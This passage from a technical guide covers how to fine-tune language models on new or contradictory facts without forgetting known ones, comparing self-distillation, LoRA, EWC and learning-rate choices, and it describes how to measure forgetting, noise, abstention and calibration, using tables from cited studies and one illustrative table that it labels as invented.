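The researchers also tried the method on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. They evaluated the trained model's responses with AlpacaEval, in which a second model compares each response with a reference.

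| Training on Alpaca | Preferred responses (per cent) | Known facts right at the end (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention weights only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Self-distillation answered about 13 more of the 229 factual test questions correctly than standard fine-tuning did. AlpacaEval scores varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, so the small difference in response quality is uninformative.

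Self-distillation needs more computing power because the teacher also has to process the training text. When Mousavi and colleagues added a similar penalty, their runs needed two GPUs instead of one and took up to 83 hours instead of 53. In a test with invented places, Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and the model lost about 3 points on known facts, compared with about 10 when they used 76 random tokens or no penalty. A team might therefore be able to reduce the extra computation by storing the teacher's top probabilities once and reusing them in every epoch.

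*MixSD* (2026) proposes changing the training text instead of adding a penalty. It hypothesizes that words to which the original model assigns low probability cause larger and more disruptive weight changes, so the text should include the new information but stay close to what the model would generate. This fits the finding that low-probability keywords leak into unrelated answers.

### Training only part of the network

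A team that wants to teach a model a new style or task can protect its old facts by making new ones hard to learn. Training only the attention weights did this in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. In the Alpaca test, the model also kept more factual knowledge with this method than with any other method tested, but its responses improved less.

The protection depends more on how much the model learns than on which weights the team freezes. Each feed-forward block in the model has three matrices, named gate, up and down.

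| Weights trained | New facts learned (per cent) | Known facts still right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward, down matrix only | 8.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward, gate and up matrices | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| Whole feed-forward block | 94.1 | 78.2 |

These figures come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Kaplan and colleagues report that in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, so they had to train only a single attention matrix, such as the key or value matrix. A team with an 8-billion-parameter model should check that the model is not learning the new facts.

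### Low-rank adapters and frozen layers

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the trainable part is the product of two thin matrices, which the method adds to each frozen weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales their effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 128 has about 1 million trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

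Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA learned recent events about as well as full training if the rank was high enough. On questions about events after its cut-off, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.484 before further training, 0.525 with LoRA at rank 128, 0.534 at rank 256 and 0.540 with full training. LoRA saved memory but not time, because each step still had to pass through the whole model. It also makes mistakes easy to undo, since removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

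Low-rank adapters do not reliably protect old facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with a rank-64 adapter got 83.4 per cent of known facts right, compared with 78.0 per cent after full training. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with Pythia-160M and their dataset of invented people. They combined their replay method, STOC, with three ways of updating the model. The table gives the percentage of answers that were completely right.

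| Weights trained | New facts, 20 per cent replay | Old facts, 20 per cent replay | New facts, 10 per cent replay | Old facts, 10 per cent replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0 | 25.2 | 77.4 | 7.2 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 65.3 | 17.8 | 69.3 | 2.0 |
| All except the first six layers | 75.7 | 29.8 | 74.9 | 21.6 |

LoRA did worse than full training on both old and new facts. With 10 per cent replay, freezing the first six of the model's 12 layers tripled the share of old facts it retained and reduced new learning only slightly. Freezing is a reasonable option for a team short of replay text, although this small model still lost most of the old facts.

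### Learning rate and the order of training stages

A team also has to choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B at nine rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Scores on news questions peaked near 3 × 10⁻⁵ and fell sharply at higher rates, for events both before and after the cut-off. Average accuracy on general tests was still rising at 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the best rate for the news questions. They suggest that large updates displace precise facts more easily than broader reasoning skills. They tested all nine rates on only this one small model, so the tenfold gap may not hold for others.

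A lower rate does not eliminate forgetting. Across 191 results from different models, rates, datasets and adapter ranks, models that gained more answers also lost more:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx 0.60 \times \text{acquisition} + 0.025$$

If training turns 20 per cent of all answers from wrong to right, this line predicts that it also turns 14.5 per cent from right to wrong. The gap between gains and losses was widest at learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, a sensible range for first trials. Scores levelled off within the first third of training in the two models checked, so a short run may be enough.

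Öncel and colleagues recommend continuing pretraining before instruction tuning. When they did this with OLMo2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the new knowledge survived the instruction tuning. Later training on human preferences improved recall further in OLMo2 but slightly reduced it in Llama. A team that starts from a base model has to do the instruction tuning itself, which is a real drawback. Starting from a chat model avoids this work but risks damaging the model's ability to follow questions.

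### Penalties on changes to the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights themselves. In the version that Wang and colleagues analyse, the usual loss on the new text gains an extra term,

$$R = \frac{k}{2}\left(\omega_1 d_1^2 + \omega_2 d_2^2 + \cdots\right)$$

where d_1 is the distance the first weight has moved since the new training began, ω_1 is that weight's estimated importance to old knowledge, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The sum continues in the same way over all the weights.

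EWC's weakness is that it leaves weights with low importance free to change. Suppose two weights support the answer "Italy" for Milan, with importance 1 and 0. The penalty holds the first in place, but new training can change the second until another country scores higher than Italy. Wang and colleagues argue that old knowledge about a token survives only if every weight linking it to a possible answer is important, which they consider unrealistic in a language model. In their theory, EWC therefore changes how fast the model forgets but not the final result. Consistent with this, EWC slowed forgetting early in training in their experiment, but the final loss of old knowledge was the same. A very strong penalty could do further damage.

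Kaplan and colleagues found a small lasting benefit. They ran several methods in the same experiment and report the best setting of each.

| Method | Known facts still right (per cent) | New facts learned (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Equal penalty on every weight change | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
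| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on known facts to 86.9 per cent, but the model then learned only 44.4 per cent of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-distillation to the fact that interference changes the relative scores of competing answers. Self-distillation penalises changes in outputs, so it restricts these score changes directly, whereas EWC penalises changes in weights, whether or not they are harmful. Self-distillation also limited drift in the internal representations of known places to about 5 per cent, the same as when the new places had random identifiers.

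### Discarding the largest updates

Sun and colleagues reduced the leakage of new facts into unrelated answers by discarding the largest weight updates and applying the rest. This worked in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the new text. A common pruning method does the opposite and keeps the largest updates, on the assumption that they matter most.

They discovered the effect by chance and suggest a link to gradient clipping, which privacy researchers use to limit how much a model learns from any one example. Their experiments inserted only one or two surprising texts at a time and measured leakage, so a team with 10,000 facts should treat pruning as optional and test it on a small batch first.

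### Why a similar penalty stopped learning in another test

Mousavi and colleagues also used forward KL to penalise departures from a frozen model's output probabilities, but found almost no learning. OLMo's average score rose from 41 per cent to at most 43. The experiments differed in at least four ways, so their seemingly contradictory results may be compatible.

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues |
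|---|---|---|
| Reference model | A copy already trained for one epoch on the question format | The original model |
| Penalty weight | 1 | 10 |
| Training data | Short questions, half about known facts | Updated Wikipedia pages |
| Weights trained | All | Low-rank adapters on the query and value matrices in attention |

The penalty weight could have a large effect. Suppose the reference model is certain that Berg runs Norvik and the new text names Lind. If both parts of the loss are averages over the same tokens and τ is 1, the formula for the best compromise gives

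$$\Pr(\text{Lind}) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda} = 0.5 \text{ for } \lambda = 1, \qquad 0.09 \text{ for } \lambda = 10$$

At a penalty weight of 10, the model would keep answering "Berg" however long it trained, because "Lind" would reach a probability of only 9 per cent. If the fact were new, the model would have only weak guesses to begin with, and 9 per cent would be enough to make "Duarte" its most likely answer. A strong penalty should therefore block contradictory facts more than new ones.

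Mousavi and colleagues also tried a weight of 1 with the previous epoch's model as the reference. This produced OLMo's best result, 49 per cent after two epochs. The formula may explain this, because with a moving reference Lind's probability can rise from 50 per cent after one epoch to 75 after the second and 87.5 after the third. But a moving reference also lets drift accumulate. By epoch 10, OLMo's score had fallen to 42, and its average on the general tests had dropped from 64 to 56, the same as with no penalty.

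Adapting only the query and value matrices may also have limited learning. These matrices are part of attention, and Kaplan and colleagues' small model learned hardly any new facts when only its attention weights could change. Öncel and colleagues, who got good results with LoRA, also put adapters on the feed-forward blocks.

Kaplan and colleagues' tests support the first two explanations. Their model learned new facts much more slowly when the original model was the teacher, and raising the penalty weight to 1.5 also delayed learning. These tests used one small model and short questions. Mousavi and colleagues introduced the moving reference and the lower weight together, so we cannot tell which of them helped. They report that they chose a weight of 10 because it performed best with the original model as the reference, which suggests that a weaker penalty alone would not have solved the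 problem. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet changed these four conditions one at a time.

### Matching the method to the goal

For contradictory facts, the calculation suggests applying the output penalty only to replayed text and known facts, which would protect other knowledge without preserving the answer the team wants to replace. This is untested, and neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Öncel and colleagues separated contradictory facts from new ones. The Norvik team should try it on a dozen contradictions before using it on all 200.

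| Goal | First choice | Settings | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn new facts | Self-distillation with replay | Train the feed-forward blocks; use a teacher that has adapted to the format, a penalty weight near 1 and a learning rate near 3 × 10⁻⁵ | The best results come from short questions, not documents |
| Learn only a style or task | Train attention weights only, or a single attention matrix in larger models | Use examples built on familiar facts where possible | Responses may improve less than with full training |
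| Replace contradictory facts | Retrieve a dated document, and train only if the old answer persists | Use varied, dated text; leave these facts out of the output penalty | No direct test of this combination |

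## Testing the trained model for lost and conflicting facts

To find out whether training did harm, a team has to ask the original and trained models the same questions and compare their answers one by one. An average score can hide large losses and shows little about their cause.

### Counting gained and lost answers

Let b_i be 1 if the original model answers question i correctly and 0 if it does not, and let a_i be the same for the trained model. Over N questions,

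$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-b_i)\,a_i, \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,(1-a_i)$$

A is acquisition and F is forgetting, so accuracy changes by A − F. The table gives these figures, as percentages of all questions, for the six models that Öncel and colleagues trained on newer web pages. The questions are true-or-false and are about events before each model's cut-off.

| Model | Gained | Lost | Net change |
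|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 |

On a test of 13,442 questions, Llama 3.2 3B gained about 1,800 correct answers and lost about 1,400, roughly a sixth of those it had before. Its accuracy rose by about 3 points, which hides the losses. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy hardly moved, although one answer in six changed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that such gains and losses do not cancel out, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

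Question format can reverse the result. On multiple-choice questions about the same period, Llama 3.2 3B gained 8.2 per cent and lost 10.8 per cent, so its accuracy fell.

### How much of the change is noise

A model that knows nothing gets half of all true-or-false questions right by luck. If it guesses afresh after training, a quarter of its answers will go from right to wrong without any loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues estimate this effect by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. The share of answers lost by luck is then

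$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\text{acc}_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-\text{acc}_{\text{after}}\right)$$

For Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy went from about 61 to 64 per cent, the formula gives 0.39 × 0.36, or 14 per cent. The model lost 10.4 per cent, so by this estimate luck could explain the whole loss. The formula also gives 14 per cent for lucky gains, which is more than the model gained.

The estimate is probably too high, because it treats the guesses before and after training as independent, and a lightly trained model will repeat many of its old guesses. It is still a good reason to avoid binary questions. If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent, then by the formula, luck accounts for 6 points of forgetting with two options and 2 points with four. Lucky guesses are even less likely on open questions about names.

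A team can measure the noise by asking the original model every question twice, with different solved examples in the prompt, and counting how many answers change. It can then train a second copy with a different random seed and compare the two trained copies. If 6 per cent of answers are right in the first copy and wrong in the second, a loss of 10.4 per cent from the original model is partly noise. Subtracting one figure from the other is less useful than a stricter count, for example counting a fact as lost only if the original model gave it under at least nine of ten prompts and both trained copies fail to give it under most of them.

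Öncel and colleagues retrained two of their models, and Llama 3.2 3B's score on earlier events changed by only 0.003. They give just the average scores for these reruns, so we cannot tell how many individual answers changed.

Asking again does not show whether another set of questions would have given a different result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise, and calls the variation in a model's answers to the same question prediction noise. When two models answer the same questions once each, the standard error of the net change, which covers both kinds, is

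$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A + F - (A-F)^2}{N}}$$

For Llama 3.2 3B, the standard error is 0.42 points, so a rise of 3 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the same rise could easily be due to chance. Wang found that the numerator of the fraction is usually close to acc(1 − acc), which also holds here (0.236 against 0.238), so a team can estimate before training how many questions it needs. At 90 per cent accuracy, detecting a fall of 2 points takes about 900 questions, or more if many of the questions concern the same few companies, because those answers tend to change together.

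An answer can also seem lost because the model no longer follows the required format. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained further on code answered a question about a US president and then kept writing code, which made the answer hard to extract. Other models replied with a number when the test required a letter. The team should read a sample of the answers that seem lost and ask those questions again with solved examples in the prompt.

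### The test sets

Each kind of damage needs its own questions.

| Test set | Example | Result the team wants |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts absent from the training text | The home port of a shipping company the documents never mention | No losses beyond the noise |
| New facts | Who runs Kestrel Tooling? | Ines Duarte, in every phrasing |
| New facts held back from training | The head of a supplier whose documents the team removed | No rise in correct answers |
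| Contradictory facts | Who runs Norvik Freight? | Tomas Lind now, Anna Berg for 2025 |
| Namesakes of the new subjects | Who runs another company called Kestrel? | No more losses than for other known facts |
| Invented subjects | Who runs Quellmar Castings? | The model says it does not know |

Kaplan and colleagues trained on some facts that the model already answered reliably and held out others of the same kinds. The trained facts showed whether the model had learned the question format, and the held-out facts showed whether stored knowledge survived. A team should do the same, and search both its documents and its replay text to confirm that the held-out facts are absent. It should also include some facts the model knows less firmly, because training damages those more.

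Questions about new facts should use wording that does not appear in the training text. Zucchet and colleagues randomly split the sentence templates for each invented person into training and test templates. The split differed from person to person, so a model could not succeed by memorising sentences.

The held-back facts are needed because a model's score can rise without the model learning the facts being tested. Öncel and colleagues wrote questions from pages published after their last training data, so the training data could not have contained the source articles. Five of the six models still improved on these questions. The average gain across all six was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the main test of events after the cut-off. Much of the gain on the main test may therefore have come from better judgement about recent events in general. Names are harder to guess than true-or-false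 answers, but a team should still check whether scores also rise on the held-back facts.

For each contradictory fact, the team should ask the question in about ten phrasings and classify the result as the old answer, the new answer, neither, or an inconsistent mixture. If the model names Lind in seven phrasings and Berg in three, the result is inconsistent, even though Lind has the majority. A mixture of Lind and random names is also inconsistent, but it suggests weak learning rather than a conflict, so the team should record which names appear.

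The team should score each response by which person it presents as the current chief executive. Counting the words of the correct answer that appear in the response, as Mousavi and colleagues did, would give "Anna Berg, succeeded by Tomas Lind" full marks whichever name was correct. The team should score the questions about 2025 separately.

The namesake set tests for interference. To build it, the team can compare the model's internal representations of the new names with those of companies it learned about in pretraining, and pick the 200 closest companies. The team also needs 200 companies from pretraining with less similar names, matched to the namesakes by how firmly the model learned the facts about them. Otherwise, the model might lose more facts about the namesakes simply because it had learned those facts less firmly.

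### Invented subjects and abstention

To invent names that sound real but belong to nothing, Bang and colleagues recombined parts of real names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked databases to confirm that the results did not exist. For businesses, events and products, they had two language models propose names and a third combine them, because models often recognise names they made up themselves. They then discarded any name that a web search found. The Norvik team should also search its own documents for each name.

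Bang and colleagues measure the false acceptance rate, the share of invented subjects that a model treats as real. A model can score well by refusing every question, so they also measure how often it refuses questions that Wikipedia answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13 per cent of the invented subjects but refused 83 per cent of the answerable questions. Mistral 7B accepted 86 per cent and refused 8 per cent. These models date from 2024, but the trade-off applies to any model, and a team that reports only one of the rates could mistake a model that refuses too often for an honest one.

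A base model has had no instruction tuning and may never output "I don't know". The prompt should include a few solved examples, at least one with "I don't know" as the answer. The team should use the same prompt before and after training.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. A team can compute confidence as the share of sampled answers that agree, or ask the model to state a percentage. These can differ, so it is worth checking both. The usual summary sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

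$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_g - \text{conf}_g\right|$$

ECE is the expected calibration error, and n_g is the number of answers in group g. For example, if 1,000 answers are split into two groups, the first might have 600 answers with an average confidence of 95 per cent, of which 80 per cent are right. The other 400 might have an average confidence of 50 per cent, with 45 per cent right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

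The team should calculate this separately for each test set, because in a combined figure, overconfidence about invented companies could cancel out low confidence about new facts. After self-distillation, low confidence in correct new answers is normal, because the penalty keeps their probability low.

In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, the model was less confident about subjects it had never seen than about those it had learned. If the team's model behaves the same way, the team can set a confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer. To choose the threshold, it can compare the model's confidence about Kestrel and the other new companies with its confidence about invented companies. If the two ranges overlap almost completely, no threshold will reliably separate the companies the model has learned about from those it hasn't.

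### When to stop training

The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it averages over every token in the new documents. In a 500-token document about Kestrel, the name "Ines Duarte" might take up four tokens, so the loss can fall a lot as the model learns the company's house style, even if it hasn't learned the name. The loss also doesn't measure whether the model has forgotten facts that the documents never mention.

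In the 100-epoch run by Mousavi and colleagues, recall fell from about 38 per cent to between 20 and 23, and accuracy on general tests fell from 50 per cent to below 30. Neither decline was visible in the loss, which dropped quickly and levelled off. However, the researchers had chosen their learning rates for low loss, so a rate chosen for recall might have done less damage.

A team should run a short version of its tests during training, most often near the start, because old knowledge can disappear within a few hundred updates, as it did in the biography experiment by Zucchet and colleagues. If the Norvik run has 2,000 updates, the team could test after 50, 100, 200 and 400 updates, and every 200 after that.

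One bad result is not enough reason to stop training, because recall of old facts can recover. Averaging results over neighbouring checkpoints removes much of the noise. In one of Wang's examples, the difference between two models was 1.7 standard errors at a single checkpoint and 3.5 when he averaged each question's result over five consecutive checkpoints.

Before training, the team should set a limit on how far the score on known facts may fall, such as 2 points. It can then keep the checkpoint that has learned the most new facts within that limit, and end the run once the average fall across several checkpoints exceeds it. The final test needs different questions, since some of the best checkpoint's score will be due to luck when it is chosen from many.

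### Separating the causes

To find out whether new facts, contradictory facts or the change of style caused the damage, the team has to train a separate copy of the original model on each kind of material. Even a careful test of the finished model cannot distinguish between these causes.

The copies need the same number of tokens and updates, the same learning rate and the same styles of document. Kaplan and colleagues compared training on known facts alone with training on a mixture of known and new ones, but the known-only set seems to have had half as many examples and so half as many updates per epoch. The difference probably did not matter, because accuracy stayed level throughout the run on known facts, but it is easy to avoid.

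The Norvik team could use 200 facts of each kind, with 500 documents of 500 tokens for each fact, or 50 million tokens per run. The replay-only run would use facts the model already knows, written in the same styles as the other facts. A fourth run would use 50 million tokens of the full mixture in its planned proportions. At the training speed assumed for the team's earlier trial, each run would take about 2.3 hours.

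The figures below are invented. The first column gives the percentage of known facts lost, measured on 1,000 unrelated questions. The second gives the same percentage for 200 questions about companies with names similar to those in the training run. The last column gives the percentage of questions about invented companies that the model answered as if the companies were real.

| Run | Unrelated facts lost | Namesake facts lost | Invented companies accepted |
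|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked again | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Replay only | 3 | 3 | 31 |
| New facts only | 6 | 15 | 48 |
| Contradictory facts only | 11 | 12 | 33 |
| Full mixture | 4 | 8 | 41 |

The replay-only run's losses barely exceed the noise, so the style of the documents does little harm. Subtracting these losses from those of the other runs gives the damage due to the facts themselves. New facts lower scores by 3 points on unrelated facts and 12 on namesakes, which suggests interference between similar names. They also make the model accept many more invented companies. Contradictory facts lower scores by 8 points on unrelated facts and 9 on namesakes, so their damage is more widespread.

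Differences between runs have a standard error of about 1 point on the unrelated questions and nearly 3 points on the namesakes, so the differences seen here are too large to come from the choice of questions. The team should still repeat each run with another seed, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

The separate runs show which material is harmful, but not how much harm it does in the full mixture, where replay protects some of the old facts. To measure that, the team can train on the full mixture again with known facts in place of the contradictory ones. If the loss of unrelated facts falls from 4 to 3 per cent, the contradictions caused only about 1 percentage point of the loss.

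### After instruction tuning and preference training

Teams usually follow base-model training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and perhaps preference training, which teaches the model to favour responses that people or other models rate more highly. Either stage can change which facts the model recalls. Öncel and colleagues applied the same two stages to models with and without continued pretraining (CPT). The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on their news questions about events before and after the cut-off, with two CPT learning rates for Llama.

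| Stage | OLMo2 7B, no CPT | OLMo2 7B, CPT | Llama 3.1 8B, no CPT | Llama 3.1 8B, CPT at 10⁻⁶ | Llama 3.1 8B, CPT at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55 | 60 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| After SFT | 48 | 53 | 51 | 52 | 54 |
| After SFT and preference training | 48 | 54 | 53 | 51 | 54 |

OLMo2 kept its advantage of 5 to 6 points through both stages. Llama had gained only 1 or 2 points from CPT, and the version trained at the lower rate finished 2 points behind the model without CPT. Differences this small may not be meaningful, since retraining the same model changed some scores by up to 0.015.

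All five versions scored much lower after SFT than before. Part of that drop may come from the test, because Öncel and colleagues had the tuned models write out their answers. But models can also lose knowledge during instruction tuning. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting afterward, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, along with gains in mathematics. A team should therefore repeat the known-fact test after every stage, using the same prompts and scoring.

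Later rounds of CPT need the same check. Öncel and colleagues updated Llama 3.2 3B in three rounds, each with six months of web pages. The model's score on events from the first half of 2024 rose from 0.482 to 0.506 in the first round and was still 0.503 after the third. Revisited web pages may have helped here too.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
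| Many answers change in both directions, but the average is steady | Guessing, or equal gains and losses | Testing: rerun with open questions before changing the training |
| Answers seem lost, but return when the prompt includes solved examples | The model no longer follows the format | Testing first, then instruction tuning |
| Known facts disappear even in the replay-only run | Too high a learning rate, or unfamiliar styles | Update method, then the opening stage of the mixture |
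| Namesakes lose more than other known facts | Interference between similar names | Mixture: add pages about similar names; update method: try self-distillation |
| The contradictory-only run does the most damage | Contradictions disturb unrelated facts | Sorting: confirm that each one is real; then use retrieval where possible |
| The answer is Lind in some phrasings and Berg in others | A knowledge conflict, perhaps reinforced by outdated replay | Mixture: add dates and search the replay text for Berg |
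| New facts are right only in the wording of the documents | Too little variety in the training text | Mixture: write more varied documents |
| The model names Ines Duarte as the head of other companies | Leakage from a surprising new fact | Mixture: introduce her name more gradually |
| The model accepts more invented companies than before | A habit of answering regardless | Instruction tuning: add questions with "I don't know" as the answer |
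| Recall falls while the loss keeps improving | Too many passes through the data | Update method: return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Gains disappear after SFT or preference training | The later stage overwrote the facts or made them harder to recall | Update method: change the later training data, or use retrieval for those facts |
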